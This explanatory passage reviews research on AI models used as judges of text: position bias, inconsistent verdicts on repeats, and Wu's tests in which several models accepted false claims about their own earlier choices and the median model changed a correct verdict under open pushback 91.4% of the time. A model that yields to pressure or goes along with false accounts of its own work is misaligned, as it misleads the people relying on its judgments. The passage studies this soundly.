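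Letting the judges declare a tie did not reliably help, because they often declared one in only one of the two orders. Zarei and colleagues then asked about one quality at a time, such as fluency, and compared four versions of that task. When the judges could declare a tie and also wrote an analysis of each summary before choosing, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65%. But few of the resulting labels expressed a preference, since the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons and declared a tie both times in 51–67%. The team didn't test whether the judges agreed with people.

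AI judges can also give different verdicts when asked again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict for that pair. It took 11 repeats for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. The order of the answers varied between repeats, which may explain some of these differences.

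Wu tested whether AI judges stand by their choices, as in the experiment with human annotators. Fifteen models each judged 200 pairs and explained their choices. Wu then calmly and falsely told them that they had chosen the other response, and asked them to explain further. Nine models accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The models could reread their first answer, which made the false claim easy to spot. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still almost always noticed it was false.

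Open pressure was more effective. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pushed the model to change it, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. This matters if an AI judge discusses its verdict with a person or another model. A judge that labels each pair in a single step never faces such pressure, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of its labels.

Using one AI judge for everything also removes the variety that lets some human shortcuts cancel out. Using several judges may help, but the four that Zarei and colleagues used all favoured the longer summary.

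Developers can at least show an AI judge every pair in both orders, which is cheap, and send people the pairs for which its choice changes with the order. Zarei and colleagues think their judges relied on position when they couldn't detect a clear difference in quality. If so, human annotators would receive the pairs closest in quality, where satisficing theory predicts the most shortcuts.
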